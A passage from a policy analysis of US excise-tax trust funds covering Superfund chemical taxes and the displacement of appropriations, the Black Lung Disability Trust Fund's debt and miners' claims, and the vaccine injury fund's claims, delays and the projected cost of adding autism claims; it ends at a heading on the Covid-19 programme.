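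The most convincing explanation seems to be that imports are hard to tax. A refinery only has to count barrels, but an importer has to work out which of the 42 chemicals went into a product and how much of each. The 2021 law made this harder by letting the government add a product to the taxable list once those chemicals make up 20 percent of its weight or value, down from 50 percent.

Bloomberg Law's *Complexities of the Superfund Excise Taxes Require IRS Guidance* warned that where the rules are unclear, a company can read the list narrowly or use a lower default rate, and so pay less than a cautious competitor. That would reduce receipts without anyone openly breaking the law. But nobody quoted in these accounts measured the revenue lost this way, and the original forecast may simply have been too high.

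The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the chemical tax would raise nearly $15 billion over about ten years. At the pace of the first two years, it would raise between $5 billion and $7 billion before it expires. Start-up problems alone can't explain the shortfall, because chemical receipts fell in the second year.

### How much of the money was new?

According to the EPA briefing, the taxes were supposed to add to the yearly appropriation. In 2024 Congress cut that appropriation by $744.5 million, and the EPA used tax receipts to bring the affected programmes back to their 2023 levels. Congress cut the appropriation again for fiscal 2026, from $537.7 million to $282.8 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency FY2026 Appropriations* (2026).

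The returned taxes partly displaced general revenue. Congress appropriated roughly $1.2 billion a year before the taxes returned and $283 million in fiscal 2026, a drop of about $917 million. The EPA had $1.61 billion of tax money available in fiscal 2026, so about 57 cents of each tax dollar replaced money that Congress used to appropriate, and the other 43 cents added to the budget.

| Fiscal year | Appropriation | Tax money available | Total | Displaced per tax dollar |
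|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the taxes | $1.2 billion | None | $1.2 billion | |
| 2024 | $538 million | $1.44 billion | $1.98 billion | 46 cents |
| 2025 | $538 million | $1.46 billion | $2.00 billion | 45 cents |
| 2026 | $283 million | $1.61 billion | $1.89 billion | 57 cents |

Tax receipts rose by about $145 million in fiscal 2026, but the total budget fell because Congress cut the appropriation by more than that.

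This calculation assumes that Congress would otherwise have kept appropriating $1.2 billion a year. If Congress had raised that by about 20 percent to match inflation since 2021, the displaced share in fiscal 2026 would be 72 cents. The lower figure, based on a flat $1.2 billion, seems fairer because Congress had let inflation erode the appropriation for years before the taxes returned.

The sum also leaves out the one-time payment of $3.5 billion that Congress made from general revenue in 2021. Between fiscal 2024 and 2026, Congress appropriated about $2.2 billion less than it would have at the old rate, so it has not yet saved as much as it put in. If appropriations stay at the 2026 level, the savings will exceed $3.5 billion in fiscal 2028.

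Official figures can also mix appropriations with tax money. The EPA budget request for fiscal 2027 lists $1.785 billion for fiscal 2025 and $283 million for fiscal 2026, an apparent cut of 84 percent. But the fiscal 2025 figure almost certainly includes tax money, since Congress appropriated only $538 million that year. The table above therefore uses enacted appropriations. Gómez reports that appropriations fell from $2.6 billion in fiscal 1999 to $537 million in fiscal 2024, but this exaggerates the fall in the programme's budget. The $2.6 billion must have been adjusted for inflation, since Congress appropriated about $1.5 billion at the time, and the $537 million excludes the taxes.

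Whether displacement is a failure depends on what the taxes were for. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat who campaigned for years to restore them, told Bogardus and Borst that they should supplement the programme's funding and also that they would save Americans $1.2 billion that year, but the same dollar can't do both. If the aim was to make industry pay instead of taxpayers, displacement achieved it. General revenue supplied about 20 percent of combined tax and general revenue in the early 1990s, and appropriations supply about 15 percent now. But more than half of the 2026 money did nothing to speed up cleanup.

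Faster cleanup may depend on more than money, though. Bodine argued in 2024 that the EPA already had more than it was spending. The EPA carried $1.21 billion of unspent tax money into fiscal 2026, according to OpenOMB's *Hazardous Substance Superfund*, which records the funds that the White House budget office released. Late accounting is probably part of the reason. The Treasury certified the fiscal 2024 receipts in February 2025, and the EPA did not send Congress its plan for spending them until August, less than two months before the fiscal year ended.

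Replacing appropriations with tax receipts also leaves the programme more exposed to another lapse. In fiscal 2026 the EPA moved its long-term cleanup programme entirely onto tax receipts. The chemical tax supplied 38 percent of the tax money available in fiscal 2025. If Congress lets that tax expire in 2031, the EPA will lose the income while its annual appropriation is only about a quarter of what it was before the taxes returned.

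## Why is the black lung fund in debt?

The Black Lung Disability Trust Fund is in debt mainly because the coal tax was far too low to cover the fund's costs in its first years, and the fund borrowed the difference at high interest. Unlike the Superfund taxes, the coal tax has never lapsed. Since 1990 it has nearly always raised enough to pay sick miners and run the programme, but not enough to pay off the old loans as well. Falling coal production, two temporary tax cuts and the bankruptcies of several coal companies have made the debt harder to repay.

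### Who qualifies

Black lung is the common name for coal workers' pneumoconiosis, in which inhaled coal dust scars the lungs. It has no cure and can worsen until it is fatal. From 1970 to 2016, it caused or contributed to about 75,000 deaths, according to GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2026). The most severe form, progressive massive fibrosis, became less common in the 1990s, but researchers have recently found it in Central Appalachia at rates not seen since the early 1970s. One likely reason is that miners now cut through more rock to reach thinner coal seams.

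To get benefits, a miner must be totally disabled, meaning physically unable to do their usual mining job, and lung disease from mining must be a substantial cause. Szymendera and colleagues explain that the rules also cover other chronic lung diseases that arise from mining. One of these is chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which smoking also causes, so the cause of a miner's illness is often open to dispute.

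If a miner has worked in mines for at least 15 years and has a disabling lung impairment, the government presumes that black lung is the cause unless someone proves otherwise. Congress abolished this presumption for claims filed from 1982 and restored it in 2010. A miner's survivors can also claim benefits, but railway workers, power station workers and people who live near a mine cannot, even if they have breathed coal dust for years.

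### Who pays

Congress originally wanted state workers' compensation systems to pay black lung claims if the Department of Labor judged a state's benefits adequate, but the department has never approved a state. A successful claim therefore goes first to the company that last employed the miner, or to whichever company bought its assets, and then to the fund. The fund also pays interim benefits while a company appeals, and can later recover the money from the company.

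The fund was supposed to be the last resort, but in fiscal 2025 it paid 8,939 beneficiaries while the companies paid 6,767, according to the Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*.

The fund is in debt partly because the law made it responsible for miners whose last coal job ended before 1970. The fund also had to reimburse the Treasury for benefits paid since 1974. Coal sold in 1978 was therefore taxed to pay for illnesses that miners had developed decades earlier.

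### The coal tax

Before creating the tax in 1977, Congress considered letting the Department of Labor set the rate each year at whatever level would cover the fund's costs. It chose fixed rates instead, so it has had to pass a new law whenever the rates turned out to be wrong.

| In force from | Underground coal, per ton | Surface coal, per ton | Maximum share of sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1978 | $0.50 | $0.25 | 2% |
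| January 1982 | $1.00 | $0.50 | 4% |
| 1986 | $1.10 | $0.55 | 4.4% |
| January 2019 | $0.50 | $0.25 | 2% |
| January 2020 | $1.10 | $0.55 | 4.4% |
| January 2022 | $0.50 | $0.25 | 2% |
| October 2022 | $1.10 | $0.55 | 4.4% |

Congress set an expiry date for the higher rates in 1981 and postponed it several times, but let the rates fall by more than half in 2019 and again in 2022. The Inflation Reduction Act made the higher rates permanent from October 2022.

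The low rate reduced the fund's revenue for nine months of 2022. Revenue was $180 million that fiscal year and $295 million the next, according to *Benefits for Coal Miners with Black Lung Falling Behind Rate of Inflation*, a report by the Appalachian Citizens' Law Center, which campaigns for miners.

The cap on the tax mostly benefits surface mines. In fiscal 2021 it lowered the tax on about half of surface coal, compared with less than 4 percent of underground coal. At today's rates, the cap applies to surface coal that sells for less than $12.50 a ton and underground coal that sells for less than $25. For example, the tax on a ton of underground coal that sells for $20 is 88 cents instead of $1.10.

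Coal companies pay no tax on exported coal, because the Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports. Exports were about 14 percent of American production in the first nine months of 2022. Miners who dig coal for export breathe the same dust and can claim the same benefits, so the tax on coal sold in the United States has to cover those too.

The rates per ton are not indexed to inflation and have not changed since 1986 except for the two cuts. Congress tied benefits to federal pay, so they rise over time. The fund therefore depends on the number of claimants falling at least as fast as the real value of the tax.

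### How the debt grew

By 1975 the programme had cost more than the initial $3 billion estimate, according to Department of Labor totals. Claims then surged under the part of the programme that the new fund took over. Benefits there rose from $19 million in fiscal 1977 to $583 million in 1979 and $726 million in 1980.

The fund went into debt because its coal tax raised too little to cover its costs. In its first three full years, the fund's revenue covered less than 40 percent of benefits and administration, according to GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2018). In 1980 the fund took in $251 million. Breaking even that year would have required a tax of about $1.45 a ton on underground coal, nearly three times the actual rate.

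Congress doubled the tax and tightened eligibility in 1981, but costs exceeded revenue until the end of the decade. By fiscal 1989 the fund owed the Treasury more than $3 billion.

Interest then caused most of the growth in the debt. The fund had borrowed mostly through 30-year loans, at rates between 6.5 and 13.9 percent. In fiscal 1985 it paid about $275 million in interest, half of its revenue. Congress suspended interest for five years from 1986, which kept the debt roughly level, but interest resumed in 1990.

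From that year, the fund's revenue exceeded the cost of benefits and administration in every year but one until at least 2017. The debt still grew 6 to 7 percent a year, to $10.4 billion at the end of fiscal 2008, because the fund was borrowing to pay interest on its existing debt.

The GAO found that the fund's total revenue from 1979 to 2017 was greater than its spending on benefits and administration. The fund is in debt because the tax was set too low at the start, so it had to borrow and was charged interest. Although one part of the government was charging interest to another, the debt is real, because taxpayers provided the money in the 1980s and the government had to borrow to replace it.

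### The 2008 rescue

In October 2008 Congress gave the fund about $6.5 billion to pay off part of its debt. The Treasury refinanced the rest at between 1.4 and 4.5 percent, using bonds that pay principal and interest in a single sum when they fall due. The fund's debt fell by less than Congress had paid, to $6.2 billion, probably because the government had to repay the old loans at their market value, which was above face value because of their high interest rates.

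Officials expected the fund to be free of debt by 2040. Their forecast depended on revenue from a tax on coal, but American coal production fell from about 1.2 billion tons in 2008 to 728 million in 2016 as the recession and competition from other energy sources reduced demand. Tax revenue fell short, and from fiscal 2010 the fund again had to borrow every year to meet payments on the 2008 bonds. In fiscal 2017 it borrowed $1.3 billion, almost three times its revenue.

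These new loans last only a year, and the fund repays each one by taking out a larger one. So its total debt can grow even as it owes less on the old bonds each year.

### What the GAO projected

In 2018 the GAO simulated the fund's finances to 2050, including the effect of the tax cut due in January 2019. Under moderate assumptions about coal production and new claims, the debt would reach about $15.4 billion by 2050, or $7.9 billion in 2018 prices. Other assumptions gave results from $6 billion to $27 billion.

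| Tax rates from 2019 | Debt forgiveness needed for the fund to balance by 2050 |
|---|---|
| 25% above the 1986 rates | None |
| 1986 rates | $2.4 billion |
| 25% below the 1986 rates | $4.8 billion |
| The scheduled cut of about 55% | $7.8 billion |

The simulation in the first row may be too optimistic. The GAO also raised the cap on the tax by 25 percent and did not account for customers buying less coal if the tax raised its price. A coal industry representative told the GAO that even keeping the existing rates would burden companies whose production was falling.

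Cutting benefits would not have solved the problem either. If Congress had abolished every benefit in 2019, the fund would still have owed about $6.4 billion in 2050, and the tax that coal companies pay to support sick miners would have gone entirely toward old loans.

In 2022 Congress permanently set the tax rates in the table's second row, but it has not provided the $2.4 billion of debt forgiveness that the row also includes. The fund also lost revenue during the two tax cuts. It owed $4.6 billion at the end of fiscal 2021, and its yearly borrowing has kept rising since.

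### Bankruptcies and collateral

Self-insured coal companies post security that is supposed to pay their miners if the company fails. According to WorkCompCentral's *DOL Moves to Repeal 100% Security Requirement for Coal Operators* (2026), the Department of Labor used to require too little to cover all the expected claims and treated a company's size as evidence that it could pay later. The GAO also found that the department had held too little collateral.

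The size of self-insured companies did little to protect the fund. Three large ones went bankrupt with combined black lung liabilities of about $865 million and too little security to cover them. According to the Appalachian Citizens' Law Center (2025), companies have shifted nearly $1 billion in liabilities to the fund through bankruptcy since 2014.

The fund will pay these liabilities over many years, as miners and their widows collect benefits. These bankruptcies can't explain most of the debt, since the fund owed $10.4 billion before any of them happened. The $865 million equals a little over three years of the fund's current interest.

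But the government could have prevented bankruptcies more easily than the other causes of the debt, and large ones could still come. Arch and Consol, two coal companies that rely heavily on self-insurance, have merged, and the law center warns that Arch has a long history of shedding liabilities through bankruptcy.

The Department of Labor tightened its rules for self-insured companies in December 2024. Its *Black Lung Benefits Act* rule, which took effect on 13 January 2025, required them to post security for 100 percent of their expected liabilities. The department had first proposed 120 percent.

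A week later the administration changed. In November 2025 two House Democrats, Scott and Omar, wrote to the department about reports that it was not enforcing the rule. Bloomberg Government's *DOL Ignoring Biden's Black Lung Benefits Rule, Democrats Say* (2025) traced the claim to several unnamed stakeholders who had spoken to the members' staff, so it was not firm evidence on its own. But in March 2026 Scott and Omar wrote again to complain that the department had answered only by pointing to its plan to look for alternatives to the rule.

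In its July 2026 notice, *Black Lung Benefits Act* (2026), the Department of Labor proposed to rewrite the requirements and took comments until 28 September. WorkCompCentral reported that the proposal would repeal the 100 percent requirement.

A reasonable case exists for some flexibility, since a full deposit ties up cash and could push a weak company closer to bankruptcy. But a company that can't afford to secure the benefits it owes miners is also the one most likely to leave the fund to pay them. If it doesn't make the deposit, other coal companies and taxpayers bear that risk without compensation.

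### The latest accounts

The Appalachian Citizens' Law Center, a campaign group, reports that the fund took in $281 million and spent $185 million in fiscal 2025, a surplus of $96 million. The Department of Labor's budget shows costs of $487 million for the same year, before any repayment of loans.

The campaigners' $185 million is, to within about $1 million, the sum of $153 million in benefits that the fund paid and $31 million that came from general revenue for claims made before 1974. It excludes administration and interest.

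The department's budget includes both of those, but it allowed only $132 million for benefits, probably because officials set that figure in advance. Combining the benefits that the fund really paid with the budgeted costs gives a fuller picture:

| Fiscal 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue, mostly from the coal tax | $281 million |
| Benefits | $153 million |
| Administration | $94 million |
| Interest | $261 million |
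| Shortfall | $227 million |

The fund can therefore pay for miners' benefits and administration with about $34 million left over, but it owes nearly eight times that in interest. The department similarly reports that receipts covered all of these costs and about 10 percent of debt payments.

The outlook for fiscal 2027 is worse. The department expects the tax to cover administration and only 44 percent of benefits. Its budget request implies income of about $181 million from all sources, less than the $205 million needed for benefits and administration. The fund would then have to borrow to pay benefits as well as interest. The department blames the long decline in coal production, but that doesn't explain why income would fall by a third in two years, so the forecast may be too pessimistic.

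The department expects to need $4.24 billion in one-year loans in fiscal 2027, of which $3.80 billion would repay the previous year's loans. The fund also owes the unpaid part of its 2008 bonds. If that balance has fallen since 2021 by about $126 million a year, the pace planned for 2027, the total debt would be roughly $5.9 billion.

This is an estimate because recent audited figures are hard to find. The GAO noted in 2026 that the department had not yet issued its fiscal 2025 financial statements, and that auditors had signed off on the 2024 statements only with reservations.

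The coal tax has only partly shifted the cost of black lung benefits from taxpayers to the industry. The government has paid about $48 billion in benefits since 1970, including $30 billion from general revenue for the early claims. Taxpayers also covered the $6.5 billion rescue in 2008 and will bear any of the current debt that the coal tax never repays.

### Are miners helped?

The debt has not stopped anyone's payments, because the fund can keep borrowing. A miner whose employer has gone bankrupt still gets a monthly cheque. Miners struggle instead with winning a claim, waiting for it to be resolved and living on the amount they receive.

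The GAO's 2026 report examined almost 53,000 miners' claims filed after 2012 and closed by August 2024. The Department of Labor approved 11 percent of them. The department's own approval rate is much higher, at 29 percent for fiscal 2017, but it probably leaves out many failed claims, because since 2008 the department has excluded claims denied for reasons other than their merits. In fiscal 2008, for example, it approved 560 of 4,416 claims, or 13 percent, but reported a rate of 20 percent.

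Black lung disease gets worse over time, and miners often apply before it has totally disabled them, so a low approval rate doesn't prove that the department is turning away people who qualify. The department approved 2,655 miners whom it had denied earlier in the same period because they were not yet disabled enough. Still, the process is hard to manage alone. Miners in all six of the GAO's discussion groups described doctors they thought were biased against them, and claimants had a lawyer at the first stage in only about 35 percent of claims filed in 2025.

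The typical miner gets a first decision in about eight months. If someone appeals, the wait is much longer:

| Last stage of the claim | Median time from application |
|---|---|
| First decision by the department | 0.7 years |
| Administrative law judge | Over 3 years |
| Benefits Review Board | Almost 5 years |
| Federal appeals court | About 7 years |

Appeals mostly affect miners whose claims are approved. Companies typically bring the appeals against approvals. Forty percent of approvals were appealed, compared with about 6 percent of denials. Appeals reversed only about 2 percent of all first decisions. Miners in every group told the GAO they believed companies were "waiting for them to die". The GAO can't show that this was the motive, but it counted 2,620 miners with approved claims who died before their cases closed.

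Interim benefits are the fund's best answer to these delays. Miners who win the first decision generally start receiving money from the fund while the company appeals, instead of waiting three to seven years. But a miner who later loses may have to repay it. For a miner with one dependant, a typical appeal would leave a debt of more than $35,000. Only 390 people lost an approved claim on appeal in more than a decade, and the department can waive repayment in cases of hardship, but some miners are afraid to spend the money.

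The payments are small. In 2026 a miner with no dependants gets $9,523 a year, or about $794 a month, and one with three or more gets $19,045 a year. Congress set the basic benefit at 37.5 percent of the starting salary in one of the lowest federal pay grades. A single miner got $144.50 a month in 1969, which the Appalachian Citizens' Law Center calculates is worth about $1,239 today, so the benefit has fallen 36 percent after inflation. A single adult's living costs in Pike County, Kentucky, are about $3,046 a month.

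The benefit alone does not lift a miner's household above the federal poverty line, but most recipients have other income. Of the miners receiving benefits, 93 percent are 62 or older, and most of them can probably draw a Social Security pension. About 70 percent of the younger miners also get Social Security disability payments, and their combined benefits average about $45,500 a year. The worst off are the 135 younger miners, about a quarter of that group, who receive only black lung benefits for their illness. They get an average of $13,400 a year, while the average wage in their job is $69,900.

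Medical cover may matter more than the cash benefit. The programme pays for oxygen, inhalers and breathing therapy, and one miner told the GAO that his treatment would cost close to $7,000 a month. Some miners said their former employers refused to cover things that the department had paid for during the appeal. The department doesn't check what the companies provide, but has agreed to start asking miners about it.

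Campaigners want Congress to raise the monthly benefit for a single miner by about $104, to make up for years when federal pay was frozen, and then link it to the cost of living. They argue that the coal tax can support this. The first increase would cost at least $11 million a year for the fund's 8,939 beneficiaries. The fund had $34 million left after paying for benefits and administration in fiscal 2025, but that money already goes towards interest, so the fund would have to borrow the $11 million. That is small compared with the $261 million interest bill, so keeping benefits low does almost nothing to reduce the debt.

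## Does the vaccine injury fund pay the injured?

About three-quarters of the people who get a decision from the vaccine programme now win compensation, and the trust fund has $4.7 billion in reserve to pay them. But a decision takes two to three years on average, despite the 240-day limit Congress set. The reserve can't shorten the wait because the delay comes from a shortage of people to decide claims.

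### The 1986 bargain

Between 1978 and 1981, people filed nine product-liability suits against the makers of the DTP vaccine, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. By the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year. Two of the three American manufacturers stopped making the vaccine, and the third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. These figures come from the Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*, as quoted in a letter to the health secretary from a group of public health and law scholars (Barkoff, Goldman and colleagues, 2026).

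The lawsuits followed widespread public alarm, heightened partly by sensational television programmes about injured children, according to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), an overview by the health policy research organisation KFF. The manufacturers that stayed in the market raised their prices. Many families found that winning compensation for a genuine injury was slow and expensive.

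Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which limited manufacturers' liability and in return offered injured people no-fault compensation. They claim against the government and don't have to prove that anyone designed, made or labelled the vaccine badly. They must take their claim to this compensation programme before they can sue the vaccine's maker, or the person who gave the injection, for more than $1,000. Even then, the law limits which suits they can bring.

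The vaccine tax pays for the awards. The tax is 75 cents for each disease a vaccine prevents, so a flu shot carries 75 cents and a shot against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) carries $2.25. A vaccine enters the programme only after the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends it for routine use in children or pregnant women, Congress taxes it and the health secretary adds it to the list. The programme started with six vaccines and now covers 16 types.

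### How a claim works

A claimant files a petition and medical records with the US Court of Federal Claims, normally within three years of the first symptoms. Medical staff at the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which runs the programme, review the records. The Justice Department then files a report on whether the government accepts the claim. A special master, a court officer who acts much like a judge, decides whether the claimant qualifies and, if so, how much to award.

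The easiest way to qualify is through the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists 14 injuries, the vaccines linked to each, and how soon the first symptom must appear. For example, chronic arthritis is listed only for vaccines containing rubella. Encephalopathy, a brain injury, must begin within three days of a whooping cough vaccine, or five to 15 days after an MMR shot. If a claimant's injury matches the table, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause.

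People with other injuries have to prove causation themselves. Courts use a three-part test from a case called *Althen*, which Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) sets out. The claimant needs:

1. a plausible medical theory of how the vaccine could cause the injury
2. a logical sequence of cause and effect showing that it did so in this case
3. a close fit in time between the vaccination and the first symptoms

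The claimant must show that all this is more likely than not. That is harder than matching the table but easier than winning an ordinary lawsuit, where the claimant would also have to show that the manufacturer was at fault. *Strong Medicine* (Roller, 2013) examined more than 1,500 decisions to test the complaint that the programme's procedures, which are more limited than an ordinary court's, stop people from proving causation. It concluded that the procedures do not significantly burden claimants.

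A claimant who wins can recover medical costs, lost wages and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The award for a death is $250,000. The fund also pays reasonable legal fees, usually even when the claim fails, and the law bars lawyers from taking a share of the award. Claimants can appeal to a judge and then to a federal appeals court. They can also reject the result and sue the manufacturer, though almost all who win an award accept it.

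### Leaving after 240 days

Congress originally gave special masters 365 days to decide a claim. In 1989 it cut the limit to 240 days and let claimants withdraw if the deadline passed without a decision. Claimants who withdraw this way have met the requirement to use the programme before suing, so they can then go to court.

Hardly any claim finishes in 240 days, so almost everyone gets the choice to withdraw and sue. Few people did so for years, until the cases over Gardasil, Merck's vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV). In 2022 hundreds of people, most of whom had been through the programme, sued Merck, and the courts combined their cases. The chief special master found that one lawyer had filed and then withdrawn about 320 claims so that the clients could sue. In one of these cases the special master refused the lawyer's request for more than $10,000 in fees because the petition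 had no reasonable basis.

The best-known appeal from these lawsuits concerned a different deadline, the programme's three-year limit for filing. Three claimants had missed it, and special masters had dismissed their petitions. In 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit ruled that they could not sue Merck, because only a timely petition allows a later lawsuit. It also ruled that a trial court can't reconsider a special master's finding that a petition was late. Under the decision, claimants must start with the programme, but those who file on time can still withdraw after 240 days.

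The right to withdraw protects claimants from endless delay, but a lawyer can also use it to wait out the programme and then sue, which deprives the manufacturer of the protection that Congress promised. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could extend the deadline after which claimants may withdraw, abolish it, or deny legal fees to those who leave early. Abolishing it would be hard to defend unless Congress also made the process faster, because claimants would be trapped in a slow one.

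### Who gets paid

People had filed 30,096 petitions by 1 August 2026, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics*. Special masters and judges had decided 26,670 of them, compensating 13,310 and dismissing 13,360.

That success rate of 50 percent is a poor guide to a claimant's chances today because it includes thousands of claims that vaccines had caused autism, which special masters rejected together. They dismissed 4,342 claims in fiscal 2011 and 2012, mostly these autism claims. Between fiscal 2016 and 2025, 77 percent of decided claims succeeded. *Report from the Department of Justice* (Pearlman, 2025) put the rate at about 85 percent for the 17 months to November 2025.

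One reason for the improvement is that the health department added shoulder injuries to the table in 2017. These injuries come from the injection itself and are usually much less serious than a brain injury. The claimants have changed too. Congress created the programme for children, but adults now file about 94 percent of petitions. People who had flu shots received three-quarters of the awards on petitions filed between 2006 and 2024.

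Most awards don't establish that a vaccine caused an injury. Of the successful petitions from those years, 59 percent were settled, meaning the government paid without accepting that the vaccine was responsible. The health department conceded another 36 percent, and special masters or judges decided the remaining 5 percent. Settlements have become less common and make up just under half of the awards in Pearlman's figures. Reiss and Heap (2019) warn against using the programme's awards as scientific evidence, because its standard of proof is too loose for that purpose.

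The fund has paid out $5.67 billion since 1988, including about $650 million to lawyers. The lawyers' share has risen sharply in the last decade, as the HRSA payment figures show:

| Fiscal year | Awards paid | Average award | Lawyers' share of all payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 163 | $616,000 | 5% |
| 2006 | 68 | $717,000 | 7% |
| 2016 | 689 | $334,000 | 9% |
| 2025 | 1,037 | $138,000 | 31% |

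Much of this increase comes from smaller awards. A lawyer has to collect medical records and argue about dates for a sore shoulder as well as for a brain injury, so fees don't fall in proportion to the award. Legal costs per successful claim have also risen, from about $24,000 in 2016 to $44,000 in 2025, excluding interim payments. These costs don't reduce the claimant's award, because the fund pays the lawyer separately. This lets people with small claims find a lawyer, whereas most black lung claimants start without one.

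Vaccine makers distributed about 5.65 billion doses of covered vaccines between 2006 and 2024, and people who filed petitions in those years have won 11,050 awards, or about two per million doses. HRSA states the rate as approximately one per million, but the data in its own table support two. KFF calculated 1.89 from slightly older data.

The tax on a vaccine isn't proportional to its rate of injury awards. An MMR shot is taxed three times as much as a flu shot but leads to about 1.2 awards per million doses, compared with 3.1 for flu. The mismatch could be smaller in dollars, because MMR injuries may be more expensive to compensate.

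The programme makes two awards per million doses, but the rate of injury could be higher or lower. Some people receive settlements for conditions that the vaccine didn't cause. Some injured people never hear of the programme or miss its three-year deadline, and HRSA has no count of them. The programme pays most people who file a claim, but nobody knows what share of all injured people it pays.

### Why the fund grows while claimants wait

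The vaccine fund has avoided the black lung fund's debts mainly because vaccine injuries are rare and appear quickly. Every dose is taxed, but only about one in 500,000 leads to an award. The injuries on the program's injury table appear within days or weeks, so the tax on this year's doses pays mostly for recent injuries. If fewer people get vaccinated, the fund's costs fall soon after its income does, whereas black lung costs lag decades behind coal sales.

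The tax base has been steady, averaging nearly 300 million doses a year, because doctors give most covered vaccines on a routine schedule. It could become less steady because in January 2026 the CDC stopped recommending several vaccines for all children, including the flu vaccine, which accounts for nearly half of covered doses. A federal court blocked key parts of the change in March, according to *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*, an October Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

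The fund now depends on its savings as much as on the tax. KFF gives the accounts for fiscal 2025:

| Fiscal 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Vaccine tax | $131 million |
| Interest on the fund's securities | $169 million |
| Refunds from current and earlier years | $63 million |
| Spending | $314 million |
| Increase in the balance | $49 million |

The refunds are probably money that the fund released and the programme didn't use. Subtracting them from spending leaves a net cost of $251 million, of which the tax covered just over half. The fund's position is sound as long as the reserve exists, because even without interest, the reserve's $4.7 billion would cover the remaining $120 million a year for about 39 years.

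None of this money speeds up decisions, because Congress limits the number of special masters to eight. People filed an average of 466 petitions a year between fiscal 2005 and 2014, or about 58 for each post. From 2015 to 2025 the average was 1,238, or about 155 for each post. Petitions also wait for HRSA doctors to review them and for Justice Department lawyers to respond, and Congress votes on the budget for both each year. Payment is quicker, and Rizek gives a target of three days for processing it.

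Decisions have sped up since 2014, when the GAO found that petitions filed since 1999 had taken five and a half years on average, or about three and a half without the autism claims. Since fiscal 2022, special masters have decided about 600 more petitions than they received. Roughly 3,400 are still pending, and deciding them would take more than two and a half years at the recent pace.

Limits on awards also save the fund money at claimants' expense. Congress set the caps on payments for pain and suffering and for death at $250,000 in 1986 and has never raised them. Consumer prices have roughly tripled since then, so the caps are worth about a third of what they were. Most claimants are unaffected, since the average award is well below $250,000, but the caps matter to people with the worst injuries and to bereaved families.

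The fund could probably afford higher caps. The Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act, a bill introduced in 2026, would increase both caps to $600,000 and require at least ten special masters. If 100 awards a year reached the cap, which is only a guess, the increase would add $35 million a year in costs, less than the fund's growth in fiscal 2025. Congress did not pass earlier versions of the bill.

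### What would autism claims cost?

The fund's balance is large only because the programme pays for rare injuries. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary since 2025, has argued that it should also cover conditions such as autism, but the evidence does not support this. In a proceeding that began in 2002, special masters examined several theories of how vaccines might cause autism and found no causal link. In 2019 the health department again concluded that the evidence did not support one.

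Kennedy's department has nevertheless considered ways to admit autism claims, an adviser confirmed in September 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *RFK Jr. Mulls Adding Autism Symptoms to Vaccine Injury List*, 2025). In March 2026 a group of petitioners, including the lawyer Aaron Siri, asked the department to add hundreds of injuries to the table. Barkoff and colleagues object that the petition reverses the burden of proof, because it asks the department to add any injury that scientists have not ruled out as an effect of vaccination. The petition also relies on package inserts, where manufacturers list health problems that people reported after vaccination, without any finding that the vaccine caused them.

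The secretary can't change the table alone. An advisory commission gets at least 90 days to review a proposed change, and the public gets 180 days to comment. Opponents can then challenge the change in court. The department dismissed half of the commission's members in January 2026. In October 2026 the table still listed 14 injuries.

The most detailed cost estimate is in The Regulatory Review's *Adding Autism Claims to the VICP Would Likely Destroy It* (2025), an essay by Peter Grossi, who teaches law at the University of Pennsylvania. Grossi counted only "profound" autism, which covers people with an IQ of 50 or less or with little or no speech. The calculation runs as follows:

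- About 3.7 million children are born in the United States each year, and about 93 percent get vaccinated before they start school.
- Profound autism affects 4.6 in every 1,000 eight-year-olds, so about 16,000 vaccinated children a year would have it even if vaccines played no part.
- The programme has paid around $2 million for serious brain injuries, which makes $32 billion a year.
- The three-year filing limit would let about 48,000 children claim at once, at a cost of nearly $100 billion.

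Grossi's later essay, *Stress-Testing Proposals to Add Autism to the VICP* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), estimates the backlog at $250 billion if courts apply a clause allowing claims for injuries up to eight years old. It also estimates that the fund would run out if the new rules covered 2 to 5 percent of profound autism cases. These percentages are consistent with the fund's $4.7 billion balance if they apply to the backlog, since $4.7 billion is about 2 percent of $250 billion and 5 percent of $100 billion.

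KFF Health News described the main figures as federal estimates, but only the autism prevalence data came from the government. The rest is Grossi's, and it assumes that every eligible family would claim and win. Grossi has also worked on the defense side of such disputes, in cases over the diet drug fen-phen, according to Bexis, a drug litigation blogger who worked on them too. The essay makes the fund look stronger than it is by putting its tax income at about $250 million a year, almost twice the $131 million that KFF reports. *How RFK Jr could add 100b a year to the debt* (2025), a Left Brain Right Brain blog post that admits to being very rough, gives a range of $17 billion to $100 billion a year.

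A total far below $32 billion could still ruin the fund. If one in twenty of the children in Grossi's yearly estimate won an award, the cost would be $1.6 billion a year, about 12 times the current tax income. Paying all the children in the estimate would require a tax of about $183 for each disease a vaccine prevents, and Grossi says the vaccines sell for $20 or $30 a dose. The special masters would be overwhelmed even sooner. At about 1,300 decisions a year, 48,000 claims would take 37 years, and people with well-established injuries would wait in the same queue.

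A smaller change to the table could also be expensive. Many autistic children have seizures, and a seizure is usually the first thing a claimant must show for encephalopathy. The current rules keep most of these children out because they require the seizure to come within days of the vaccination and exclude cases with other causes, such as stroke. If the department relaxed the time limits, more children whose seizures happened to follow a vaccination would qualify. Grossi wants the department to test any proposal against health records it already has, which include about 750 eight-year-olds with profound autism and a history of seizures.

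An empty fund would also put the liability shield at risk. The fund can't borrow, so claimants would have to wait for new tax income, and many would probably use their right to sue instead. Grossi expects manufacturers to stop making childhood vaccines if that happens. That fear is reasonable, since two of the three DTP makers left the market in the 1980s. But the law now bars suits over a vaccine's design, and claimants would have to prove in court that vaccines cause autism, so companies would be better protected than they were then.

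### The Covid-19 programme without a levy

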